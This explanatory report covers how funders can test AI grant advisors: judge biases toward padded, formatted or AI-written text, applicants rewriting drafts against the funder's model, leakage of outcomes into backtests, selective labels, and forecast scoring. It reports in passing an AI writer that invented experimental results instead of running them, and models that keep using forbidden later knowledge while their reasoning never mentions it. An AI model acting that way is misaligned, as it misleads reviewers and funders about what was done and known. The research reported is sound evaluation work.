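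Two studies reached different results on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations no higher than 0.011 for any model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the padded version by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the original by 12. Both studies included Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference probably comes from the method. Ordinary long and short answers differ in many ways that can hide a length bias, while Soumik's pairs isolated the effect of padding. Soumik's test therefore matches the choice an applicant faces when deciding whether to pad a proposal.

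Layout had an even larger effect. When Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five models preferred the formatted version by margins of 40 to 76 points. Two people who judged a sample of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Converting every application to plain text before the AI reads it would easily remove this advantage.

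### Preference for AI-written text

Converting an application to plain text doesn't remove its writing style. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan for each of eight projects. Four human reviewers scored the two groups almost equally, with averages of 3.52 out of 5 for the researchers' plans and 3.51 for the AI plans. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the researchers' plans an average of 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 3.47 and 4.41.

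Better grammar doesn't explain the gap, because ChatGPT had already corrected the researchers' plans. The gap was widest for clarity and structure, and also wide for planning tools and resources. The scoring guide rewarded a precise list of datasets, software and computing needs, which AI-written plans usually had. The AI reviewers may have followed the guide literally while the human reviewers discounted boilerplate. The human scores are also an imperfect standard, because the reviewers had to guess who wrote each plan before scoring it. They guessed right more than 70% of the time, so some may have marked down plans they suspected were AI-written.

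In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI polish the wording of human-written papers without changing the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the AI reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. The AI reviewers also scored AI-written papers higher than human papers on the same topics in 66% of comparisons and lower in 26%, even though the AI that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. For the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, human judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI's 33%.

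Which AI an applicant uses can matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that candidates whose résumés were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who had written their own. Liu and colleagues found no such preference between models from the same company. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates. In the worst pairing of writer and screener, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost out to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop did worst, which puts applicants who can't pay for a better model at a disadvantage.

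The largest advantage shrank from 0.45 to 0.12 points out of 10 when the screeners also saw the candidates' CVs. A grant advisor that is also given accounts, past results and references should likewise depend less on how the application is written.

### Applicants who write for the machine

Those experiments used applicants who weren't trying to exploit the reviewer, but real applicants will try. If a funder uses a well-known model, an applicant can ask the same model to score a draft, rewrite it and repeat until the score stops rising. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Geraint Rees of University College London warns that if AI agents both write and review applications, the system will end up measuring how well they imitate what funders rewarded before.

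Some of this rewriting improves the work. When Li and colleagues had an AI revise papers in response to AI reviews, human checkers found improvements on 81 of 174 fixable problems. A funder can estimate how much of a gain is only style by asking one model to rewrite an application to raise its score without adding or changing any facts. Any rise is an advantage that an applicant could gain through rewording alone.

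Bulla and Mikula (2026) argue in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that polishing proposals with AI has already seriously damaged grant evaluation. A well-written proposal used to be some evidence of a capable researcher with a worked-out plan. Now that everybody can use AI to write well, the form of a proposal is no longer much evidence of its scientific substance. Their example is the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where the share of proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold fell from about 20% in previous years to about 5% in the 2025 round.

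As a result, many proposals had scores near the top. *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*, by NKS MSC, the programme's German contact point, reports 15,836 proposals above the threshold and funding for 1,610. Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded.

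Bulla and Mikula show that the change coincided with the spread of AI, but not that AI caused it. Reviewers might have become more generous, for example. But Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that scores had been stable from 2018 to 2024. Applications then rose by almost two-thirds in 2025. So many new applicants would normally bring more weak proposals, yet the number below the threshold roughly halved, which makes polishing with AI a plausible explanation.

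This happened when human experts did the scoring, so keeping AI out of assessment would not solve it. American evidence also suggests that people can favour AI-assisted writing. Northwestern University's *chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more of it were more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health, although they were less distinctive.

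When applications look closer in quality, any reviewer's errors matter more. In the British data, two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24. If polishing halved the visible spread in quality but didn't change the reviewers' individual quirks, the correlation would fall to about 0.07.

Bulla and Mikula recommend allocation methods such as lotteries among the many good proposals. Munger objects that a lottery encourages everyone to submit more applications, which an AI can write for almost nothing. Rees would put more weight on things AI can't simulate, such as a researcher's record. A program officer's interview serves a similar purpose, because an applicant who doesn't understand the polished plan will struggle to answer questions about it.

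### What a pass is worth

An advisor that fails these tests has a problem that its funder should fix or work around. If it can't detect that a budget makes no sense, there is little reason to trust it with harder judgements. Passing is necessary for good judgement but shows fairly little, because a careful proofreader with no idea which research matters could pass most of the tests.

The limitation is clearest in tests of importance. In one alteration, Thorne and colleagues changed a promised "significant boost" in the efficiency of translation to a "fundamental shift". This changes the applicant's claim but not the value of the idea. Nobody can edit a routine proposal into one that will start a new field in twenty years, so nobody can directly test whether an advisor would notice the difference. Contested applications are also usually for different projects with respectable plans, and finding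 flaws in those plans may not help much in choosing between them.

Funders rarely put their human reviewers through the same tests. Thorne and colleagues asked experts to judge comments but did not ask them to find the planted flaws, so there is no human score to compare with the AI's 21%. People might do much better or might also miss most of the budget errors.

People would remember the first version, so a funder would have to give the sound application to some reviewers and the damaged one to others. If reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically vary by 0.8 points, the funder would need about 40 reviews of each version, spread over several proposals, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop. Getting that many would be hard, because reviewers are volunteers who already turn down most requests. Program officers are even harder to test with fictional applications, since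 an officer may start by phoning the applicant.

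## Replaying past funding rounds with an AI advisor

In a backtest, a funder gives an AI grant advisor old applications without the decisions, then compares the AI's choices with what the funder decided or with what the projects achieved. This can test how the AI chooses between two sound projects, whereas altering an application shows only whether it notices a flaw such as a broken budget. Funders' archives contain many such choices, and for some of them the funder also knows how the projects ended.

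### A replay at Stanford

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, published in February 2026, describes a replay of more than 200 applications from four years. The organisation receives over 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers (academics, practitioners and staff) score them against a shared rubric and shortlist about 15, which subject experts then examine more deeply. The AI system was meant to help with the shortlist, and the test went roughly like this:

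1. Several AI agents studied each application. Some reviewed the literature and similar projects, and others assessed the proposal as an academic or a practitioner might.
2. A final agent read two applications along with all the notes on them, chose the stronger and explained why.
3. The system repeated this for more than a thousand pairs.
4. An Elo algorithm, the method used to rank chess players, turned the wins and losses into a ranking.
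5. Staff checked how well the AI's ranking picked out the proposals that the organisation had eventually funded, and compared this with the generalist reviewers' ranking.

Under Elo, beating a strong opponent raises a proposal's rating more than beating a weak one. With common chess settings, a proposal rated 1600 should beat one rated 1400 about 76% of the time. It gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't. A pool of 70 proposals has 2,415 possible pairs. A thousand matches would cover fewer than half of them, but each proposal would still take part in about 29. Playing that many matches averages out random errors, but not a consistent preference for polished prose.

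The AI identified the funded proposals as well as the generalist reviewers did. In the organisation's current round, it ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. This saves perhaps $40 per letter, which is small next to the cost of a grant. The timing may matter more, because the AI's reports contained the kind of detail that subject experts normally provide four months later.

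### Why past decisions are a weak yardstick

Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist, and uses its own funding decisions as the best signal it has. But a funding decision doesn't show how a project turned out, so this backtest, like an agreement study, would give a perfect score to an AI that copied the funder's mistakes.

The yardstick probably favoured the human reviewers, because their shortlist decided which proposals the experts saw. If these generalists dropped a brilliant proposal, nobody could fund it, and the AI got no credit for ranking it first. The test may also have favoured the AI in another way, because Stanford Impact Labs lists its investments on its website. Agents that review the literature and look for similar projects could find the grant announcement or a paper the grant funded. The published account mentions no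 safeguard against this.

The AI's shortlists also differed slightly from the reviewers'. Stanford Impact Labs is not especially worried by this, since the AI did well on the funded proposals and may have noticed something that reviewers missed. That is possible, but the backtest provides no evidence either way, because nobody funded the proposals that only the AI would have shortlisted.

In its 2025–2026 cycle, the organisation also ran the AI alongside its normal process. Reviewers worked as usual, and the key decision-makers saw the AI's reports just before they settled the shortlist. The reports matched many of the human assessments and added new points about marginal proposals. They also helped staff find better subject experts and prepare interview questions. Holding back the reports was a good idea because people formed their views before the AI could influence them. The final shortlist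 is not purely human, though, so any later comparison should use the choices reviewers made before they saw the reports.

Early analysis suggested the AI might change decisions more in certain fields or for certain methods. Stanford Impact Labs says it is very hard to tell whether this is bias or better judgement. More replays against the organization's own decisions won't show which it is, but the projects' results might.

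### When the AI already knows the ending

A replay scored on real outcomes is fair only if the AI has no access to those outcomes. Leakage occurs when the AI's training data or a web search reveals how a past grant turned out. It biases the comparison in the AI's favor, because the officers made their recommendations before anyone knew the results.

The AI may know how a past grant turned out even if it never saw the application or the funder's final report. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that later events produce both the outcome and the text a model trains on. The AI could learn the outcome from a news story about a busy clinic, or from a review article that calls a technique a dead end.

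Even a faint memory of the outcome can make an AI's forecast score much better than it should. Zhang and Stadie treat a contaminated forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the true outcome. They use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Suppose an AI would honestly give a project a 30% chance of success, and the project succeeded.

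| How far memory pulls the forecast towards the truth | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | 0.49 |
| Halfway | 65% | 0.12 |
| All the way | 100% | 0 |

If memory of the outcome moves a forecast halfway to what happened, the score improves by three-quarters as much as if it moved the forecast all the way. In general, if *b* is the score the forecast would get without memory, and *w* is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that memory moves it, the unearned improvement is *b* × *w*(2 − *w*). This improvement is largest when the outcome was surprising and well covered by the press, which is usually true of the rare great successes that matter most to research funders. For example, an AI that ranks 1990s applications for work on messenger RNA has been trained on text about the Covid vaccines.

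Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's articles stated how certain forecasting questions had turned out. One article per question improved that copy's average Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. On questions with no such articles, it did no better than the other copy. With 64 articles, leakage helped most where the model was weakest, improving the score by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest.

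Zhang and Stadie show that funders can't reliably detect leakage by checking whether an AI does better on events from before its training ended. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers appeared after training, and four of the five still did better on the older questions. Training legitimately gives models more information about the months just before it ended, which helps them predict events soon afterwards. The check can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

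A better sign is a sudden drop, exactly at the training cut-off, in a model's performance relative to a model that couldn't have known the answers. Zhang and Stadie found one for GPT-5.5, whose advantage fell by 0.078 at its cut-off in December 2025. They found no significant drop for the other leading models at theirs, but the tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

Web search adds to the problem because date filters can let through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. The answers to all the questions were already known. Google returned at least one page with major information about later events for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

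Some pages with old publication dates contained newer information. One was a missile database that its owners kept updating, and another was a 2016 article with a 2023 headline in its sidebar. Omissions can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there wasn't one. Similarly, a charity's current website might reveal that a programme failed by leaving it out.

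On 93 questions for which Google had found a page with the answer, an AI scored 0.24 (lower is better) when it read only pages without later information. That is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. When it read the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.11. The effect would be smaller across all questions, because Google found no page with the answer for many of them. But leaks were more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, and a funder interested in long-term results has to go back much further than 2021.

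Even after the bad pages are removed, search results can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages that remain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search for an obscure applicant may likewise favour pages that became important only because the applicant later succeeded.

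The choice of test cases can also give away answers. If a funder in 2026 asks whether a team will produce a working vaccine by 2035, and says the result is already known, the answer is very probably yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this flaw.

### Ways of hiding the ending

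The easiest remedy is to tell the AI to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this with nine models on 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). Without the instruction, the models did much better on events from before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that gap.

Reading the AI's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned forbidden events, yet their remaining gap was larger than other models'. Part of the gap may reflect legitimate knowledge or harder questions. To test the second possibility, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on events from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, did better (0.136) than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September (0.204). The two did about equally well on later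 events, so the questions were not simply harder, although DeepSeek's legitimate knowledge of that autumn may also have helped.

A stricter remedy is to use only results that appeared after the model's training ended. Developers' stated cut-off dates are approximate, so Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a few months' margin or using the model's release date. Even this is not enough for grants. Suppose a funder made a grant in 2020, a developer released a model in June 2026, and the project's final results appeared that autumn. The model's training data can't include the results, but it may include six years of news about the project's progress. A clean test would also need an application newer than the model, so the funder would again have to wait for results.

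Funders can also hide names. *VCBench* (2025), which tests how well AI models predict which company founders will succeed, removed or blurred names, exact dates and sums of money in founders' profiles. This reduced how often models could identify the founders by about 80% when the models could search the web and by 92% when they couldn't. Masking works even better for plain numbers. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models tried to identify companies from disguised stock-market data, and the best had the right company among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, close to chance.

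A grant application is harder to disguise because the idea identifies it. A proposal to pay parents in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated is recognisably from New Incentives, even with the name removed. Removing the idea as well would leave nothing to judge. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) also warns that masking can damage a text's meaning. A funder could ask a model to name each disguised applicant and drop the applications it recognises, but that would tend to remove the famous successes.

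The remaining option is a model trained on no recent text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models whose training text stops at the end of successive years from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents one whose training text stops in 1999, which in principle could judge applications from 2000 with no knowledge of what followed. But these models are tiny. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as Gemma 3 27B, the weak judge in the British study, and Thelwall and colleagues found that Gemma's one-billion version did substantially worse than the 27B version. If such a small model picks grants badly, a funder learns very little about the systems it might use.

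Older models may be more useful for measuring leakage in a newer one, but only if the two are well matched. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, they found no significant leakage. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055. The weaker model gained less from being close to the events, so some of Qwen's legitimate knowledge looked like leakage.

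### The results that nobody has

Suppose a funder somehow prevents all leakage. It takes an old round in which the officers funded 20 applications and asks the AI to choose 20 from the same pool. The AI and the officers agree on 12.

| | Officers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications both chose | 6 of 12 succeeded | 6 of 12 succeeded |
| Applications only this advisor chose | 3 of 8 succeeded | Unknown, from 0 to 8 |
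| Total | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 to 14 of 20 (30% to 70%) |

The officers' success rate is 45%. The AI's could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because the officers turned down eight of its choices, so those have no results (the selective labels problem).

The AI is ahead of the officers only if at least four of its eight choices with unknown outcomes would have succeeded. Leaving those eight out gives the AI a success rate of 50% (6 of 12) against the officers' 45%, but that comparison is misleading because the officers chose the same 12.

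A larger archive doesn't narrow the range by itself, because the range's width, 40 percentage points, is the share of the AI's choices that have no result. With 2,000 choices and the same overlap, the AI's rate would still lie between 30% and 70%. If the advisors had agreed on 18 of the 20 choices, the range would be only 10 points wide, but there would also be fewer disagreements to learn from.

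The funder can narrow the range by assuming that rejected applications would have succeeded no more often than funded ones. Then at most 45% of the eight rejected applications the AI picked would have succeeded, and its overall success rate can't exceed 48%. But this assumes the officers were good at rejecting the right applications, which is a large part of what the backtest was meant to measure.

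Evaluators could also fill each gap with the result of a similar application that the officers funded, but this would make the AI look better than it is if an officer had rejected its choice because of something that isn't in the file, such as a worrying phone call. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information produces misleading evaluations, and develops ways to calculate a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only ranges when the person deciding saw more than the algorithm. It has to assume that the recorded information accounts for the decisions to give a single figure.

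### Ways of narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to ask rejected applicants what happened next. Suppose two of the eight rejected applicants the AI would have funded found other money and succeeded. They would presumably have succeeded with this grant too, so the AI's minimum rises to 8 of 20. Suppose also that other teams tried the methods that three more of the eight had proposed and showed that those methods can't work. The maximum then falls to 11 of 20. The range is now 40% to 55%, which is much narrower but still includes the officers' 45%.

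Those two successes raise the AI's success rate but add little to the value of its choices, because they happened without this funder's money. Following up on rejected applicants shows how they did without a grant, but not how the other projects would have done with one.

YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition, is an unusually good example of a funder following up the applicants it rejected. It gave about 1,200 young entrepreneurs almost $50,000 each on average. Judges typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each anonymous plan and scored it out of 100. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, by McKenzie and Sansone, uses interviews conducted three years later with 85% of a sample of about 2,500 winners and non-winners. Of the winners, 94% were running a business, compared with 58% of the non-winners. Because the organisers chose many of the winners by lottery, earlier research could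 show that the grants themselves had helped.

The judges' scores did not predict survival, sales or profits among winners or non-winners. Among winners, the scores were weakly related to the number of employees, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for grant size. Simple models based on traits such as age, gender and ability did somewhat better. Machine learning with 566 possible predictors did not noticeably improve on them, and even the best models identified only about a fifth of the firms that reached the top tenth.

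This is discouraging evidence about both people and algorithms, with two qualifications. Nearly all the plans had passed an earlier screening, so the judges may have been better at rejecting hopeless applicants than at ranking promising ones. The algorithms also used only survey answers and application data, not the plans, which averaged 13,000 words. A modern language model could read all the plans. If it did not recognise the businesses, the competition would make a much better backtest than most funders' archives.

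A funder can also estimate what money would have done for rejected projects by comparing applications just above and just below the funding cut-off. If the cut-off is 70 points, an application with 71 is probably about as good as one with 69, but only the first gets a grant. Suppose 50% of the applications just above the cut-off succeed, compared with 30% of those just below it. The grant then raises a borderline project's chance of success by about 20 percentage points, and the funder can add this to the success rate of the unfunded borderline projects that the AI chose.

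The funder would need about 180 applications on each side of the line to estimate that effect to within 10 points either way. The estimate also applies only near the line, so it is little help in predicting how the AI's top choice would have done if the officers ranked it last. And the method works best when funders follow the scores closely, but program officers often have good reasons not to.

Differences in leniency between officers can also help. Kleinberg and colleagues used such differences to compare an algorithm with American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Only released defendants can commit new crimes, so the outcomes for the rest are missing. But some judges release many more people than others, and courts assign cases to judges roughly at random.

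The same method could work for grants. Suppose a funder randomly assigns 100 applications to a lenient officer, who funds 40, and another 100 to a strict officer, who funds 20. Eight of the strict officer's 20 grants succeed. The AI reviews only the 40 applications the lenient officer funded, since the funder has results for all of them, and rejects the 20 it ranks lowest. If ten of the remaining 20 succeed, the AI has outperformed the strict officer while funding the same number, although a real test would need far more applications to rule out luck.

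*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that this method, known as contraction, has shown algorithms outperforming some judges on bail decisions. For grants, it tests the AI only as a second filter after a lenient officer, so it can't show whether the AI would find good projects that even that officer rejected. Many foundations also assign applications by subject instead of at random, so the strict officer may work in a harder field. The same paper describes a shortcut that counts a case as a failure if several decision-makers consistently reject it. In grantmaking, this would count good ideas as failures whenever experts consistently rejected them.

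### How well review scores predict results

The largest replays of human judgement use records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had assessed in the same year and controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations (an imperfect measure of value) and 14% fewer patents. Panels were best at identifying the strongest work, as grants with scores that much worse produced 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1%.

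*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity (a correlation of about 0.09). If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, it would have funded 58% of the grants that turned out to be in the more cited half, compared with 50% on average in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% earned no citations.

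The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because citations vary so much that a score can predict very little about any one grant and still be useful across thousands. By Li and Agha's figures, funding the better-scored half of Fang and colleagues' grants instead of a random half would yield about 8% more citations. That gain would be substantial for an agency that spends billions on research, but a small foundation would not notice it.

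Two earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite, each at a single NIH institute, found no relationship between scores and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants, and a study that small would miss a correlation of 0.09 more than half the time. The other covered 1,492 grants and would usually have detected it, so panels may predict results better in some fields than in others.

Selective labels affect all these figures, because they cover only grants that won funding. If panels are good at rejecting weak applications, the data don't capture that skill, and 0.09 understates how well panels judge. Li and Agha's data also contain a little evidence about program officers. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50 and were funded by the NIH as exceptions. These grants did better than their scores suggested, so officers who overruled the panels seem to have known something useful.

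Nobody has yet compared a modern AI grant advisor with these panels in a similar test. Thelwall and colleagues mention a 2022 study of proposals to Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of project success well, but the study did not compare those predictions with expert scores. Thelwall and colleagues also object that judging proposals by their results is unfair to a sound idea that fails through bad luck, such as a vaccine with unexpected side effects. Over thousands of grants, such luck should affect the AI and the human reviewers about equally.

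Showing that an AI beats the human correlation of 0.09 with later results would take a lot of data. If the AI's correlation were 0.15, and its scores agreed with the panels' about as much as reviewers usually agree with each other, a funder would need roughly 3,500 funded grants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The NIH has far more than that, but the grants with the most complete results are also the oldest, and the AI was probably trained on the papers that came out of them.

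## Scored forecasts of what a grant will achieve

A funder can have an AI grant advisor and a program officer both write down what they expect from a grant before it begins. This avoids leakage, because the AI can't have read about results that don't exist yet, and the funder can start scoring the predictions within a year. Each grant can yield several predictions, so the funder may not need hundreds of grants to learn something. But the predictions that can be scored early are mostly about hiring, meetings and first results, while the funder cares about what happens much later.

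### From a recommendation to a score

An opinion such as "this group is strong and ready to expand" is too vague to turn out right or wrong. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helped its officers turn such opinions into predictions that could be checked. Its template for grant write-ups included an optional table for recording an event, its probability and a date. One officer gave a 70% chance that a grantee would employ people in two or more European countries besides Britain by the start of 2018. When the grant came up for renewal, or the date had passed, the officer marked each prediction true, false or not assessed. Officers could then see on a dashboard how often their 70% predictions had come true.

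The Brier score gives an officer no reason to exaggerate. An officer who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 if they write 70% and a worse score of 0.25 if they write 90%. But the officer also has to persuade a team lead to approve the grant, and 90% is more persuasive. The team lead decides within weeks, while the forecast isn't scored for a year or more.

### Open Philanthropy's record

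By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for someone who always says 50%. Prieto breaks the score into three parts in a talk, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

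0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

To calculate the parts, one groups the predictions by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. A figure of 0.004 means the typical gap was only about six percentage points. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all the events that happened, and it is largest when half of them happen, as nearly half did here.

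Resolution measures how well a forecaster tells successes from failures. It is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group of predictions happened and how often events happened overall. A forecaster who knew every answer would score 0.25. The staff scored 0.037, the same as if they had sorted the predictions into two equal piles, with 69% of the events happening in one and 31% in the other. That shows some skill, but not much for people who had investigated the grants.

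Perfect calibration would have improved the overall score only to 0.213. The staff already knew roughly how uncertain they were, so further improvement had to come from knowing more about each project. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and is unsure whether spending longer would be worth their time. An AI's time costs much less, so it may add the most by studying each project for longer.

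Staff forecasts were most clearly wrong at the top of the scale. Staff gave eight events a chance above 90%, and slightly more than half of them, about five, happened. If each had really had a 95% chance, five or fewer would happen less than 1% of the time. Staff were probably overconfident, but eight predictions are too few to show by how much.

There are stronger reasons to doubt the record as a whole. The officer who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, because that officer was in touch with the grantee. Suppose that, for one prediction in 20, officers marked a 70% forecast true when a stranger would have marked it false. Strict marking would then have raised the average score to about 0.237 and removed more than half of the staff's advantage over always guessing 50%. Also, 45% of the predictions that were ready for scoring had not been marked true or false. These were not a random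 sample, since many concerned grants that might still be renewed.

Outside scorers would be more neutral, but Prieto lists several obstacles. Grant files are confidential, the predictions are too detailed for a stranger to judge without help, and a grantee may resent someone who keeps asking for evidence.

Only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead, and about half were for two years or less. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Prieto's explanation is that staff chose what to predict and may have avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. This makes the result less encouraging for a funder with distant goals.

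Letting advisors choose their own questions causes other problems when a funder compares them. In one prediction, staff gave an 80% chance that they would want to renew the grant. An officer who makes that prediction can help make it true, and an AI would score well on it by predicting what the officer will want. The Brier score also treats all questions as equally important, so staff could earn a good average if they did well on ten predictions about hiring but missed the one about whether a vaccine works. A funder can fix this by having a third party write the questions and by giving each question a weight before the grant starts.

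Some of Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that the exercise was worth the effort, partly because it had little connection to decisions. Prieto also saw no sign that the forecasts were becoming more accurate. Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still make predictions about their grants.

### GiveWell's late answers

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 forecasts with known outcomes, out of 660 that staff made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. Moving every forecast a little towards 50% would have reduced both errors.

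GiveWell could not score some of its forecasts on time. When it funded the chlorine dispensers in January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its April 2023 estimate of their cost-effectiveness would be at least 6 to 8 times that of giving cash. By April 2023, nobody had updated the estimate because there was too little new data.

The delay probably changed whether the forecast came true. Evidence Action's own monitoring still looked good at the end of 2023, and an update based on it would have made the forecast true. After the independent surveys, GiveWell estimated the value at 5 times that of cash, which makes the forecast false. An advisor who predicts a funder's future estimate is therefore partly predicting which data the funder will have by then.

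GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. A consistent bias like this is easy to correct once someone has measured it, either by changing an officer's habits or by changing an AI's instructions.

In late 2024, GiveWell put some of its questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus and offered prizes for insightful comments. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, the second-highest-rated comment was a sharp critique of a grant in Sierra Leone. Most of its claims had no bearing on the forecast, but the judges valued its challenge to GiveWell's assumptions. A funder that compares advisors only by their Brier scores would give no credit for such a critique.

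### AI forecasters against skilled people

On public questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems of late 2026 forecast about as well as skilled humans. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Metaculus, which has AI systems (bots) and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The table compares the combined forecast of the best bots with that of the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

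| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so a funder that averages many cheap models may do much worse than one that picks a few good ones.

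The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions.

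Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. The Metaculus rounds partly address this objection, because the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

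Its other objection matters more for grants. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and the AI systems see the current market price for these. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten the price, so the result doesn't show that people are better. The market questions are therefore a poor measure of how well anyone forecasts without a price. A grant advisor would have no market price for a question such as whether a small charity will open its second clinic.

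Grant predictions also tend to look further ahead than tournament questions, with less public information to go on. Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all resolved by the end of May. Half of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about outcomes more than two years away, often at organisations that no newspaper covers. An officer who has heard that a grantee's director is about to resign has an advantage over an AI that hasn't. But program officers aren't superforecasters, and an AI that matches superforecasters on public questions might easily do better than a guess that an officer makes in a few seconds.

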